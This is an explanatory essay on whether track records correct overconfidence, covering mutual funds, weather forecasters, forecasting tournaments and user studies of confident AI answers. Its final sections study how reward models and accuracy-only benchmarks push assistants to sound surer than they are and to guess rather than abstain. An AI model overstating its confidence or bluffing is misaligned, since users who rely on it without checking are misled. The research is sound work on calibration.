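Mutual fund investors put their own money at stake and can easily look up every fund's past returns, but it is hard to tell whether a good return came from skill or luck. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, compared American funds' actual results from 1984 to 2006 with 10,000 simulations in which no manager had any effect on returns. After costs, investors in actively managed funds earned about 1% a year less than they would have from comparable passive portfolios. Few managers seemed skilled enough to cover their funds'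 costs.

Before expenses, some managers did appear better than others. Fama and French estimate that true skill varied between funds with a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year, so fewer than one fund in six added more than 1.25%. Suppose luck moves a fund's annual return around its benchmark with a standard deviation of five percentage points. With the same error rates as before, an investor would need about 99 years of returns to show that a manager who really adds 1.25% a year has any skill. For a manager who adds 2.5%, the investor would still need about 25 years.

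Ben-David, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Mutual Fund Investors Really Care About?*, studied flows into and out of actively managed American share funds. Between 1997 and 2011, funds with Morningstar's five-star rating attracted $656 billion. The same number of funds ranked highest on raw returns or standard risk-adjusted returns attracted between $274 billion and $326 billion, depending on the measure.

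In June 2002, Morningstar began ranking funds against others of a similar style instead of against all US stock funds. More than half of the funds gained or lost stars that month. Investors responded to the stars just as strongly afterwards, which suggests that they trusted the rating without thinking much about what it measured. They used the stars as a cue, much as people use an adviser's confident voice, though the stars came from an outside firm.

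Whether top-performing funds stay on top depends on the period. *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, by Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, covers results up to the end of 2025. It was written for S&P Dow Jones Indices, which profits when investors choose index funds over active ones. Among funds that invest in large American companies, 49% of those in the top half in 2023 stayed there in both of the next two years, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Of those in the top half in 2021, only 4.5% stayed there in each of the next four years, compared with the 6.25% expected by chance.

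The short-term result could reflect skill, but funds that hold similar shares also tend to do well together while those shares are in favour. In one sharp reversal, 49% of the large-company funds that ranked in the bottom quarter from 2020 to 2022 were in the top quarter over the next three years. Only 6% of the funds that had been in the top quarter stayed there. An investor who bought the recent winners would have done badly, though the result might have been different in another three-year period.

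In Berk and Green's (2004) model, winning funds stop beating the market even though their managers are skilled and their investors are rational. Investors correctly identify the skilled managers and send them money until their funds are too large to outperform. But Fama and French say their results reject most of the model's predictions about fund returns. Ben-David, Li and colleagues (2022) also found that investors chase past performance among index funds, whose managers are not trying to pick better shares. It is hard to see how these investors could be learning about skill.

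Other researchers had found that investors respond less to returns that came only from a rising market, which would be a sensible adjustment. Ben-David and colleagues simulated investors who made no such adjustment and just chased returns and star ratings. They got the same result when they ran one of the earlier tests on the simulated data, so that test can't show whether investors make the adjustment.

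Poor records do have consequences. Ganti and colleagues report that 23% of the worst-performing quarter of funds in one five-year period merged or closed in the next, compared with 10% of the best-performing quarter. But when results are mostly luck, this removes unlucky managers along with bad ones. A fund's returns also don't show how confident its managers were, so even a perfect ranking of funds would not directly penalise overconfidence.

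### Why weather forecasters are well calibrated

Weather forecasters have much better conditions for learning. The US National Weather Service has published probabilities of rain nationwide since 1965. The forecaster gives a probability for a particular place and period, and soon finds out whether it rained. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from American forecasting programmes that forecasters could give reliable probabilities based on their own judgement.

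Commercial weather forecasts are also fairly reliable. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked 14 months of forecasts for 42 places in the United States. The Weather Channel's near-term forecasts were well calibrated when they gave a 40% to 90% chance of rain, but not when they gave a chance below 30% or above 90%. Overall, the company predicted rain too often, especially from April to September.

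The company also artificially avoided saying 50%, according to a conference paper by Bickel, Floehr and Kim, who say that its policies and tools affected how reliable its forecasts were. They don't say why it had this rule, but it may be because customers take 50% to mean that the forecaster doesn't know. If so, a commercial forecaster with good scores was still adjusting its numbers for how they sound. The bias towards rain may have a similar cause, since people probably complain more about unexpected rain than about forecast rain that doesn't fall.

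Such habits are small compared with the bold stock adviser's overconfidence, but they are easy to find because there is so much data. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, used almost 13 million forecasts, or about 500,000 per provider for each day of lead time. If an outcome happens 69% of the time after forecasts of 70%, about 13,000 independent forecasts are enough to detect the error. Forecasts for neighbouring towns on the same day are not independent, so researchers would need more than 13,000, but they have many more than they need.

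Customers may have had little to do with this success. Forecasters who see their errors every day can correct themselves even if no viewers switch channels, and meteorologists care about their scores for professional reasons. Weather forecasting is good evidence that quick feedback on numerical claims can produce calibrated advisers, but much weaker evidence that competition for customers does.

### Tournaments that select for accuracy

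A forecasting tournament asks many people the same questions, such as whether a government will fall by a certain date, and scores the probabilities they give. Tetlock has run tournaments since the mid-1980s. In 2011, a research agency of the US intelligence community began a much larger series, and his group took part. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that the results suggested people could find talented forecasters and develop their talent in ways earlier work had not discovered.

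Tournaments can identify skill faster than separate records can, because everyone answers the same questions. Suppose one forecaster is right 75% of the time and another 70%. On 10% of questions only the better forecaster is right, and on 5% only the worse one is. An organiser needs about 365 shared questions to tell them apart, compared with 980 per forecaster if they answer different questions. Scoring their probabilities instead of counting right answers can reduce the number further.

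An organiser can also select a group without being sure about any individual in it. Suppose forecasters are right 70% of the time on average, their true accuracy has a standard deviation of three percentage points, and each answers 100 questions. The top 2% will appear about 13 points better than average. Most of that gap is luck, but they should still do about four points better than average on the next 100 questions. Someone who hires only the winner takes a bigger risk than someone who averages the selected group's forecasts.

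A tournament that awards a single prize to the most accurate forecaster encourages exaggeration, as in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, so its rules need some care. Tournaments also cover only questions with clear answers and deadlines, and clients often want advice on other questions. Tetlock says that political experts are good at asking insightful questions and imagining possible futures, neither of which a Brier score measures.

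It is also uncertain how much success in tournaments changes what buyers do. When Tetlock, a tournament organiser, was asked what effect the tournaments had had on the intelligence agencies, he said this was still to be determined, though interest in keeping score was growing.

### When a record corrects overconfidence

These professions differ in several ways that affect how well a record can work.

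| | When results arrive | What the forecaster claims | Who keeps score | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasters | Within days | A probability of rain at a given place and time | Forecasting services and researchers | Taxpayers, advertisers and business customers |
| Tournament forecasters | By each question's deadline | A probability for a defined event | The organiser | Sponsors who want accuracy |
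| Stock analysts | Within about a year | Earnings per share, usually without a probability | Employers, data firms and researchers | Brokerage houses, which also profit from sales |
| Mutual fund managers | Daily, though skill may take decades to show | Often no specific forecast | Rating firms and index providers | Investors, through fees |
| Television pundits | Often after years, or never | Often a vague prediction | Usually nobody | Media companies that want an audience |

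Fast results are not enough to discipline forecasters. Fund returns arrive every day, but each one is such weak evidence of skill that investors mostly end up following luck. Employers can check the clear claims stock analysts make, but they also want something other than accuracy. Weather and tournament forecasters, by contrast, make numerical claims about definite outcomes, someone keeps a full score, and nobody who pays them has an obvious reason to prefer large errors. We can't tell which of these conditions matters most with so few professions to compare.

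Pundits lack nearly all the conditions that let performance records discipline forecasters, although their overconfidence would be among the easiest to expose. If a pundit were as overconfident as the experts Tetlock studied, about 20 forecasts at 90% confidence would be enough to reveal it, and a regular guest on a weekly programme could make that many in five months. Viewers don't find out because pundits seldom give a probability and a deadline, and few programmes would gain by publishing the results.

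Where forecasters have been rewarded for accuracy, an organisation has usually done the scoring. Brokerage houses can compare hundreds of analysts, and tournament organisers can put the same questions to everyone. A single client usually sees too few forecasts to make such comparisons. Mutual fund investors rely on a rating firm instead, but its ratings help them only if they measure performance that persists.

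## How people respond to confident AI answers

People who use an AI assistant rarely have a scored record of its past answers, so they mostly have to go on the answer and how sure it sounds. Without feedback, people tend to trust confident human advisers. If they treat assistants the same way, the first step of the argument holds for AI.

A user can respond to a confident answer by believing it, acting on it, or preferring the assistant that gave it. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is a belief or attitude towards an AI system, from reliance, which is accepting or rejecting what the system produces. A cautious user may believe an answer and still look it up. Another may follow an assistant's advice every day because their employer pays for that assistant, but prefer a different one. Competition between assistants depends heavily on preference, but most experiments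 measure belief or action.

### Believing an answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people in the United States to estimate how likely it was that a language model's answers were right. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations. Some judged exam-style multiple-choice answers from GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others judged trivia answers from GPT-4o. Most had no special knowledge of the subjects, so they had to rely on the explanation. Participants could not see the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer being right.

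The researchers grouped answers by how confident people were in them, then averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. An error of 0.26 means confidence and accuracy differed by 26 percentage points on average.

| Whose confidence | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's internal confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| People who read ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
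| People who read wording that matched internal confidence | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

People who read ordinary explanations generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they had more confidence in the right answer about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so the explanations left out much of the available information about the models' reliability.

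In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Participants' confidence rose with each step. The bottom row of the table includes only the judgments where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these, people were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones, at 65% to 69%. This comparison makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between the three phrases to give good results on the same data. But the average error for GPT-3.5 over all the cut-offs they tried was only 0.20.

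How much people overestimated the models depends partly on the questions. The researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of the models' internal confidence, and GPT-4o got 63% of them right, compared with 85% in a larger sample. Someone who expected 85% understood the model quite well but still counted as overestimating it. This matters less for PaLM 2, which got about half the questions right in both sets. All three models are now old, and a user who expects 80% accuracy may be underestimating a current one, but the effect of wording on belief doesn't depend on how good the model is.

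Explanations didn't have to express certainty to be convincing. Participants had more confidence in long explanations than in short ones, although the extra length didn't help them spot mistakes. For GPT-3.5, long explanations typically had 115 words and short ones 34.

An AI's confidence can also affect how sure people are of their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who saw no explanation rated their confidence in their decisions at 5.88 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.68 when it was low. This small difference is in the same direction as in Stanciu and Fiser's experiment, where people's confidence followed that of the adviser they chose.

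### Acting on an answer

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of how hedging affects reliance on AI. In it, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included hedges, especially in the first person, participants relied less on its wrong answers and got more questions right.

Small changes in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer that began with each of many phrases:

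| Opening words | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

Every percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase. Chance may therefore explain the order of neighbouring phrases, but it can't explain the difference between 4% and 92%.

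Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested whether people also rely on confidently worded AI answers in languages other than English. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, and gave each person half the questions in English. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening of an AI's response, such as "It is most likely". They chose whether to use the response or look up the answer later. When the wording was strong, they relied on the response 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

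Japanese speakers relied more on hedged responses in Japanese than in English. GPT-4o hedged more often in Japanese, but users took those hedges less seriously, so the extra hedging may not have protected them. This would make sense if Japanese speakers often hedge to be polite rather than to express doubt. An assistant that translates its English hedges word for word may therefore convey the wrong level of confidence.

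The researchers estimate the risk of relying on a confident error by multiplying the reliance rate by how often strongly worded answers are wrong. For GPT-4o, this gives about 7% in English and 12% in Japanese. These figures are rough because the reliance rates come from geography questions and the error rates from exam questions. The reliance rates alone also don't show that people trust AI too much. GPT-4o was right on 89% of its strongly worded English answers, so using two thirds of such answers without looking them up could be sensible for a trivia question.

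In one study of AI answers, people relied more on plain statements such as "The answer is …" than on statements of strong confidence. In Gaertig and Simmons's experiments, by contrast, human advisers got higher ratings for saying "I am very confident" than for giving a plain prediction. The two studies measured different things, but perhaps people assume that a machine making a plain statement has looked up the answer. If so, an assistant that leaves out any mention of uncertainty can get people to rely on it at least as much as if it had claimed to be confident.

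Hedging helps users only if it marks the answers that are likely to be wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 210 people reviewed recorded games in which a person told an AI which puzzle pieces to place but couldn't see what it did. With the AI's usual messages, participants accepted 78% of wrong placements and couldn't tell them from correct ones. When the researchers added exact descriptions of the pieces, and hedges on moves they knew were wrong, participants accepted only 36% of wrong placements and still accepted 74% of correct ones. But those hedges relied on information about errors that an AI doesn't have. The model's own uncertainty was only slightly better than chance at detecting errors, and hedges based on it could do more harm than good. Users deferred to these hedges too, just as clients may respect an adviser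 whose confidence varies at random.

### Trivia players who ignored confidence scores

Stated confidence had much less effect on the 23 experienced trivia players studied by Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*. They competed in teams, each with two AI teammates. On some questions, the humans first agreed on an answer, then saw the AIs' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The scores did not strongly predict whether a team would switch. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted the reasons teams gave when they revised an answer:

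| Reason | Share of decisions |
|---|---|
| The AIs agreed with each other | 54.8% |
| The players' own knowledge | 35.0% |
| An AI's explanation | 4.4% |
| An AI's confidence score | 2.2% |
| An AI's reputation | 2.0% |

The players were right to ignore the AIs' confidence scores, which were almost useless for working out who was right when humans and an AI disagreed. Different people had built the 16 AIs, so 90% from one could mean something quite different from 90% from another. On one question, an AI answered "carbon" with 93% confidence while its teammate correctly answered "nitrogen" with 87%. The players' decision to ignore the scores is consistent with the calibration hypothesis.

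The recordings show only the reasons players said aloud, and people can be swayed by confidence without mentioning it. The researchers also did not assign confidence at random. A score printed next to an answer may be easier to ignore than the words "I'm certain".

Agreement, the cue teams used most, can also mislead. When a team's first answer was wrong and one AI agreed with it, the team failed to adopt a correct answer from the other AI in 64.5% of cases. Some of the AIs shared underlying models, so their mistakes were probably not independent.

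These players also knew a lot about trivia, so they could check the AI's answer against their own knowledge. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least sure of their own and 36% of the time when they were most sure. A confident assistant may therefore have the most influence over users who know the least about the subject and are least able to notice its mistakes.

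### Learning to discount an AI's confidence

The trivia players may have learned to ignore the scores because they quickly found out who was right. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this kind of learning directly in *Learning to Trust*. On each of 50 trials, their 200 participants watched coloured dots for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence. They judged whether the AI was right, found out immediately, and earned a cent for each correct judgement. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do well only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

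The AI was right half the time for everyone. Participants saw one of four versions, which differed in how confident the AI was when right and when wrong:

| Version | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Participants' accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
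| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Participants with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first. By the end they accepted only 19% of them, while accepting 92% of its right answers. They had learned that this AI was usually wrong when it claimed only 50% or 60% confidence.

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. If the AI states confidence c, the participant believes it is right with probability v, where

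log[v / (1 − v)] = b + w log[c / (1 − c)].

Here b is the participant's baseline trust in the AI, and w is the weight they give to its stated confidence. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 thinks the AI is exactly as likely to be right as its stated confidence. On average, participants started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so they thought the AI was about 65% likely to be right when its stated confidence was 50%.

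After each trial, participants compare v with the result g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. They then adjust both numbers:

change in b = α(g − v)

change in w = β(g − v) log[c / (1 − c)].

The learning rates α and β control how much a participant adjusts after a surprise. For the overconfident AI, α averaged 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.29 after a right one, while β averaged 0.05 and 0.55, respectively.

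Suppose a new participant sees this AI claim 90% confidence. The participant thinks it is 89% likely to be right. Their trust in its next 90% claim falls to about 82% if the AI is wrong, but rises only to about 92% if it is right. A confident mistake therefore lowers trust in an AI more than a confident success raises it, much as with human advisers.

People had the most trouble when confidence was a sign of error. In the reversed version, 44% of participants were still right at most 60% of the time over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other versions. These participants mostly ended up ignoring confidence, with w close to zero, while successful learners had an average w of −2.15. In a market where only experts hesitate, buyers would have to learn this reversal, and many might not manage it.

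Li and Steyvers's results for the overconfident AI are more encouraging than those of Stanciu and Fiser, whose participants largely took advisers' confidence at face value even after 120 trials. But Li and Steyvers's task was much easier, because their AI's confidence separated right from wrong answers so well that a perfect learner could have told which were which 97% of the time. The models that Steyvers and colleagues studied had far less informative internal confidence. With confidence of that quality, and an AI that is right half the time, even a perfect learner could tell right answers from wrong ones only about 70% of the time. Feedback would then be much noisier and learning slower. Everyday assistants also seldom state their confidence as a number that users could learn to correct.

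Li and Steyvers note that their participants got immediate feedback in a single session, and that learning would probably be harder without such feedback. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) show how much harder it is in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant that always argued for the right answer for some participants and the wrong answer for others.

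| | Trusted the assistant that was always right | Trusted the assistant that was always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

The researchers conclude that the two assistants were equally persuasive without feedback. They varied the assistants' accuracy but not their stated confidence. Still, a user who can't detect an assistant that is always wrong is unlikely to detect one that is merely overconfident. Reliance also started high and fell only when participants saw evidence of mistakes, as if they presumed the assistant was accurate. This presumption may be stronger for AI than for people. In the researchers' comparison, participants trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

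Using an assistant without feedback can increase trust in it. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), 300 people planned events such as a camping trip, and a random selection of them received AI advice. Those who received advice became more confident in both the AI and themselves.

### How often people check

Outside experiments, users often learn whether an answer was right only if they check it themselves. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was right about half of the questions. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

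Some participants always checked and others never did. Their prior attitudes toward chatbots, such as how much they trusted them, explained this better than features of the answer did. If this is also true of everyday use, the average rate of checking is misleading. Suppose a third of users check every answer and two thirds check none. The average is 33%, but most users never get the feedback they would need to learn that an assistant is overconfident.

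Participants who checked answers with another AI were more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search weren't. Participants received only £0.10 for each question they answered, so they had little financial reason to make an effort. People may check more when a mistake would cost them money or harm their health.

Colombatto and colleagues gave participants reason to be careful by offering a $10 bonus for the most complete plan of each event and warning them that AI systems can make mistakes. The researchers had removed a key step from each AI plan. People who used the advice wrote more detailed plans but did not check them well enough to notice important gaps. A missing step is probably harder to notice than a false statement, because nothing in the text looks wrong.

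In Sah and colleagues' study, people checked confident human advisers less often than unsure ones when checking had a price. The closest evidence for AI comes from Rathi and colleagues, whose participants could either use a response or look up the answer. Wording that made them rely on the AI more therefore also made them less willing to check. But participants only said what they would do, and choosing to look something up "later" required nothing of them. Kim and colleagues let participants consult other sources, but according to Yazan and colleagues, the study measured this with noisy self-reports. A much better test would use a browser extension to record how often people check answers that differ only in confidence.

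### Preferring an assistant

An assistant can persuade users without being the one they like best. In *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026), 98 people judged whether 40 claims were true. They could ask for advice, which came in one of eight styles. The most authoritative style, called the Oracle, stated the key evidence directly. Participants changed their answers 80% of the time after this advice, the highest rate for any style, compared with an average of 72%.

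However, participants ranked the Oracle in the middle. Their favorite style was Alternative Framing, which added loosely related context and did not reliably improve their accuracy. Every style made people more confident in their answers, including those that did not make them more accurate.

This is evidence against a simple preference for authority, but weaker evidence on whether people prefer confidence. The Oracle style was more direct than the others but did not claim to be more certain. One participant liked Alternative Framing because it gave facts and context quickly and simply, which an assistant can easily do while sounding certain. Participants particularly disliked advice that asked them questions. Each style also came with its own five claims, which may be why people liked some styles more.

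In the trivia tournaments, teams chose AI teammates before each round, knowing them only by nickname and judging them by their play. They tended to pick the better ones first. For questions that players and AIs raced to answer, the rank correlation between draft ratings and points scored was 0.81 in the in-person tournament and 0.60 online, though with only eight AIs in each, the online figure could be due to chance. When one AI interrupted a question to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence and the correct answer was "Christ", the players immediately asked to mute it for the rest of the game.

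Results may differ when people can't quickly see who was right. Yazan and colleagues cite a study by Takayanagi and colleagues in which users trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though its advice was objectively worse. Extroversion is different from confidence, but both describe how an adviser comes across and reveal little about the quality of financial advice.

It is also unclear which users would resist a confident assistant. In the experiments of Jones and colleagues, people with a high need for cognition best resisted persuasion by AI. In Price and Stone's third experiment, such people were more likely to prefer the overconfident human adviser. Both findings could be true, since someone may argue well against a particular answer and still be impressed by an adviser who seems sure.

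### Which findings about human advisers apply to AI

The evidence is strongest for belief and weakest for preference.

| Finding about human advisers | Response | Evidence for AI |
|---|---|---|
| People think a surer adviser is more likely to be right | Believing | Reproduced by Steyvers and colleagues |
| Without feedback, people follow surer advice more | Acting | Reproduced by Rathi and colleagues, though in hypothetical choices |
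| A confident mistake costs more credibility than a hesitant one | Believing | Consistent with Li and Steyvers's learning model, but no direct comparison |
| People fail to correct for overconfidence, even with feedback | Acting | Li and Steyvers found the opposite, in an easier task |
| People check confident advisers less | Acting | Supported only by what people said they would do |
| A confident manner keeps its appeal after poor results | Preferring | Not tested in these studies |
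| People choose the more confident of two equally accurate advisers | Preferring | Not tested in these studies |

The last two gaps matter most for a market. In a text chat, an assistant can write long, fluent and friendly answers, though it has no posture or tone of voice. Long explanations made people more confident in the answers, and Yazan and colleagues found that a warm style made people agree more with wrong ones. Users may not hold length or warmth against an assistant after a mistake, because neither is a claim that could prove false, just as Tenney and colleagues' participants largely forgave a confident manner.

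Researchers could test this by repeating Tenney and colleagues' experiment with two equally accurate assistants, one confident and one cautious. The confident assistant would say it is certain in one version and only write longer answers in the other. If the human results carry over, the assistant that claimed certainty would lose its advantage once people saw the accuracy scores, while the one that wrote longer answers would keep it.

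## How training and testing reward AI models for sounding sure

An AI assistant learns its way of speaking in training, where users' tastes can influence it through people's ratings of answers. Developers also want their models to score well on published tests, most of which reward guessing. These tests could make assistants overconfident even if no user preferred a confident answer.

### From raters' choices to an assistant's tone

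Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. The result is a base model, which can continue a document but doesn't reliably answer questions. They then train it on examples of good answers, and often go on to train it on human preferences. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, describe the usual procedure:

1. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one.
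2. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score.
3. The assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In the second step, training adjusts the scores R to reduce

−log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

This quantity is small when the chosen answer scores much higher than the rejected one. If raters choose one kind of answer over another with probability P, the best-fitting score gap between the two kinds is log[P / (1 − P)].

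Suppose two thirds of raters choose the more confident of two equally good answers, as Price and Stone's students did. The reward gap between the answers is then log 2, or about 0.69. In the third step, developers usually add a penalty of strength β for moving far from the original model. Ideal training then multiplies the odds of a confident answer by e^(gap/β), which here equals 2^(1/β).

| Strength of the penalty, β | Odds of a confident answer multiplied by | Share of confident answers, if it was 50% before |
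|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 32 | 97% |
| 0.1 | 1,024 | 99.9% |

A cautious human adviser would keep the third of clients who preferred caution, but preference training with a weak penalty can almost eliminate the cautious tone. Real training falls short of this idealized case, and real answers differ in much more than tone, so the table illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict how large the effect would be.

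Raters also can't easily penalise false confidence, because they judge answers without having to act on them, much like clients who never learn whether advice was right. Their instructions may not help either. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) notes that many rating protocols leave the criteria unstated, so the reward model has to infer them from the ratings. It also notes that even experts can assess citations lazily.

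*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes raters' genuine preferences from those they form on the spot from whatever stands out in an answer. A confident tone stands out, so it could sway raters who have no settled preference for it.

### How reward models score doubt

Leng and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of identical answers, one ending with a high confidence score (7 to 10) and the other with a low one (0 to 3). The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the version with the high score, whether people had chosen or rejected the answer. The researchers also asked assistants to rate their own confidence from 0 to 10. After preference training, the ratings bunched near the top of the scale.

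Raters probably didn't directly teach the reward models to favor high confidence scores, because the training data rarely contained explicit ones. The models may have learned to score confident wording higher and extended that pattern to numbers. They may also have learned from ordinary text that high scores go with good things.

Leng and colleagues then retrained a reward model to give higher scores to high confidence on chosen answers and to low confidence on rejected ones. Assistants trained with it were better calibrated than those trained in the standard way, and their accuracy was similar or higher. On school maths problems, one assistant's calibration error fell by 6.44 percentage points and its accuracy rose by 2.73. The reward model's bias was therefore causing some of the overconfidence, which the researchers reduced without collecting new ratings.

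Newer reward models still have the bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one that led a prominent ranking of reward models, by comparing direct answers with the same answers prefixed by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five scored wrong answers higher when they were direct than when they were hedged. A good reward model would do the reverse, since the hedge at least warns the reader. The five models also picked the correct answer less often when it contained a hedge, with accuracy falling by 22.6% on average.

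The researchers then found the pattern of internal activity that distinguished hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it. Afterward, each reward model scored hedged answers higher on questions where it had ranked the answers wrongly, and direct answers higher where it had ranked them correctly. The reward models had contained some information about which answers were doubtful, but their bias against hedging had masked it.

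The phrase Fein and colleagues used is close to "I am not sure", which lowered human advisers' ratings in Gaertig and Simmons's experiments. Giving a probability did not lower their ratings, so the result for reward models may not extend to an answer such as "there is about a 70% chance that it was 1912", which describes the evidence without apologising.

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review, describes a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues in which reward models scored plain statements higher than emphatic ones and gave hedged statements negative scores. Training on such scores would produce an assistant that leaves out its doubts but seldom claims to be certain, which would make it harder to fault for overconfidence when it is wrong.

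A reward model can score answers differently from how its raters would, so its scores alone don't show that raters dislike doubt. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) gives an example in which most people preferred an answer with specific technical details, but the reward model gave a higher score to a vague one that listed broad topics.

Developers can also override what raters like. Reward models used to favour long answers, so developers selected training data to remove this preference. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models penalise length so much that they sometimes score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A developer who wanted an assistant to express more doubt could presumably train for that just as strongly, and might also overcorrect.

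### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models bluff for the same reason students do in exams. They trace some wrong answers to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, which a model can't work out if it hasn't learned them. They expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

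Later training could teach a model to abstain, meaning to decline to answer or say that it doesn't know. But most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

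Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It has a 90% chance of getting each of 60 right and a 30% chance on each of the other 40.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with no penalty | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 66 | 34 | 0 | 66 | 32 | −36 |
| Abstains on the 40 hard questions | 54 | 6 | 40 | 54 | 48 | 36 |

With no penalty for errors, the guessing model wins by 12 points, although it makes almost six times as many. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained more and made far fewer errors.

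Developers use these scores to choose training data and methods and to decide which models to release, so they may select for guessing without intending to. OpenAI's own guidelines rank giving no answer above giving a wrong one, but most of the tests do not score them that way.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose taking points away for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and an abstention earns 0. A model that is right with probability p can expect this score from answering:

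p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3.

This is positive only when p is above 0.75, so the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. With a penalty of L points, the threshold is L / (1 + L). A penalty of 1 sets it at 50%, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%.

How sure a model should be before it answers depends on the harm an error would do. Inventing the meaning of an acronym is usually less serious than inventing the maximum load of a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore want each question to include the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can guess when the penalty is low and abstain when it is high.

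A 2026 paper tested whether the usual scoring discourages developers from reducing errors. It gave 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models of late 2025, then tried a simple safeguard in which each model answered twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The figures below are calculated from the published scores for the ordinary questions, which stated no penalty.

| Model | Right, without safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, without safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
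|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the safeguard prevented about 30 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also seven right ones. Most users would probably welcome this trade, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score.

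Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero when the stated rule was equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. They abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough.

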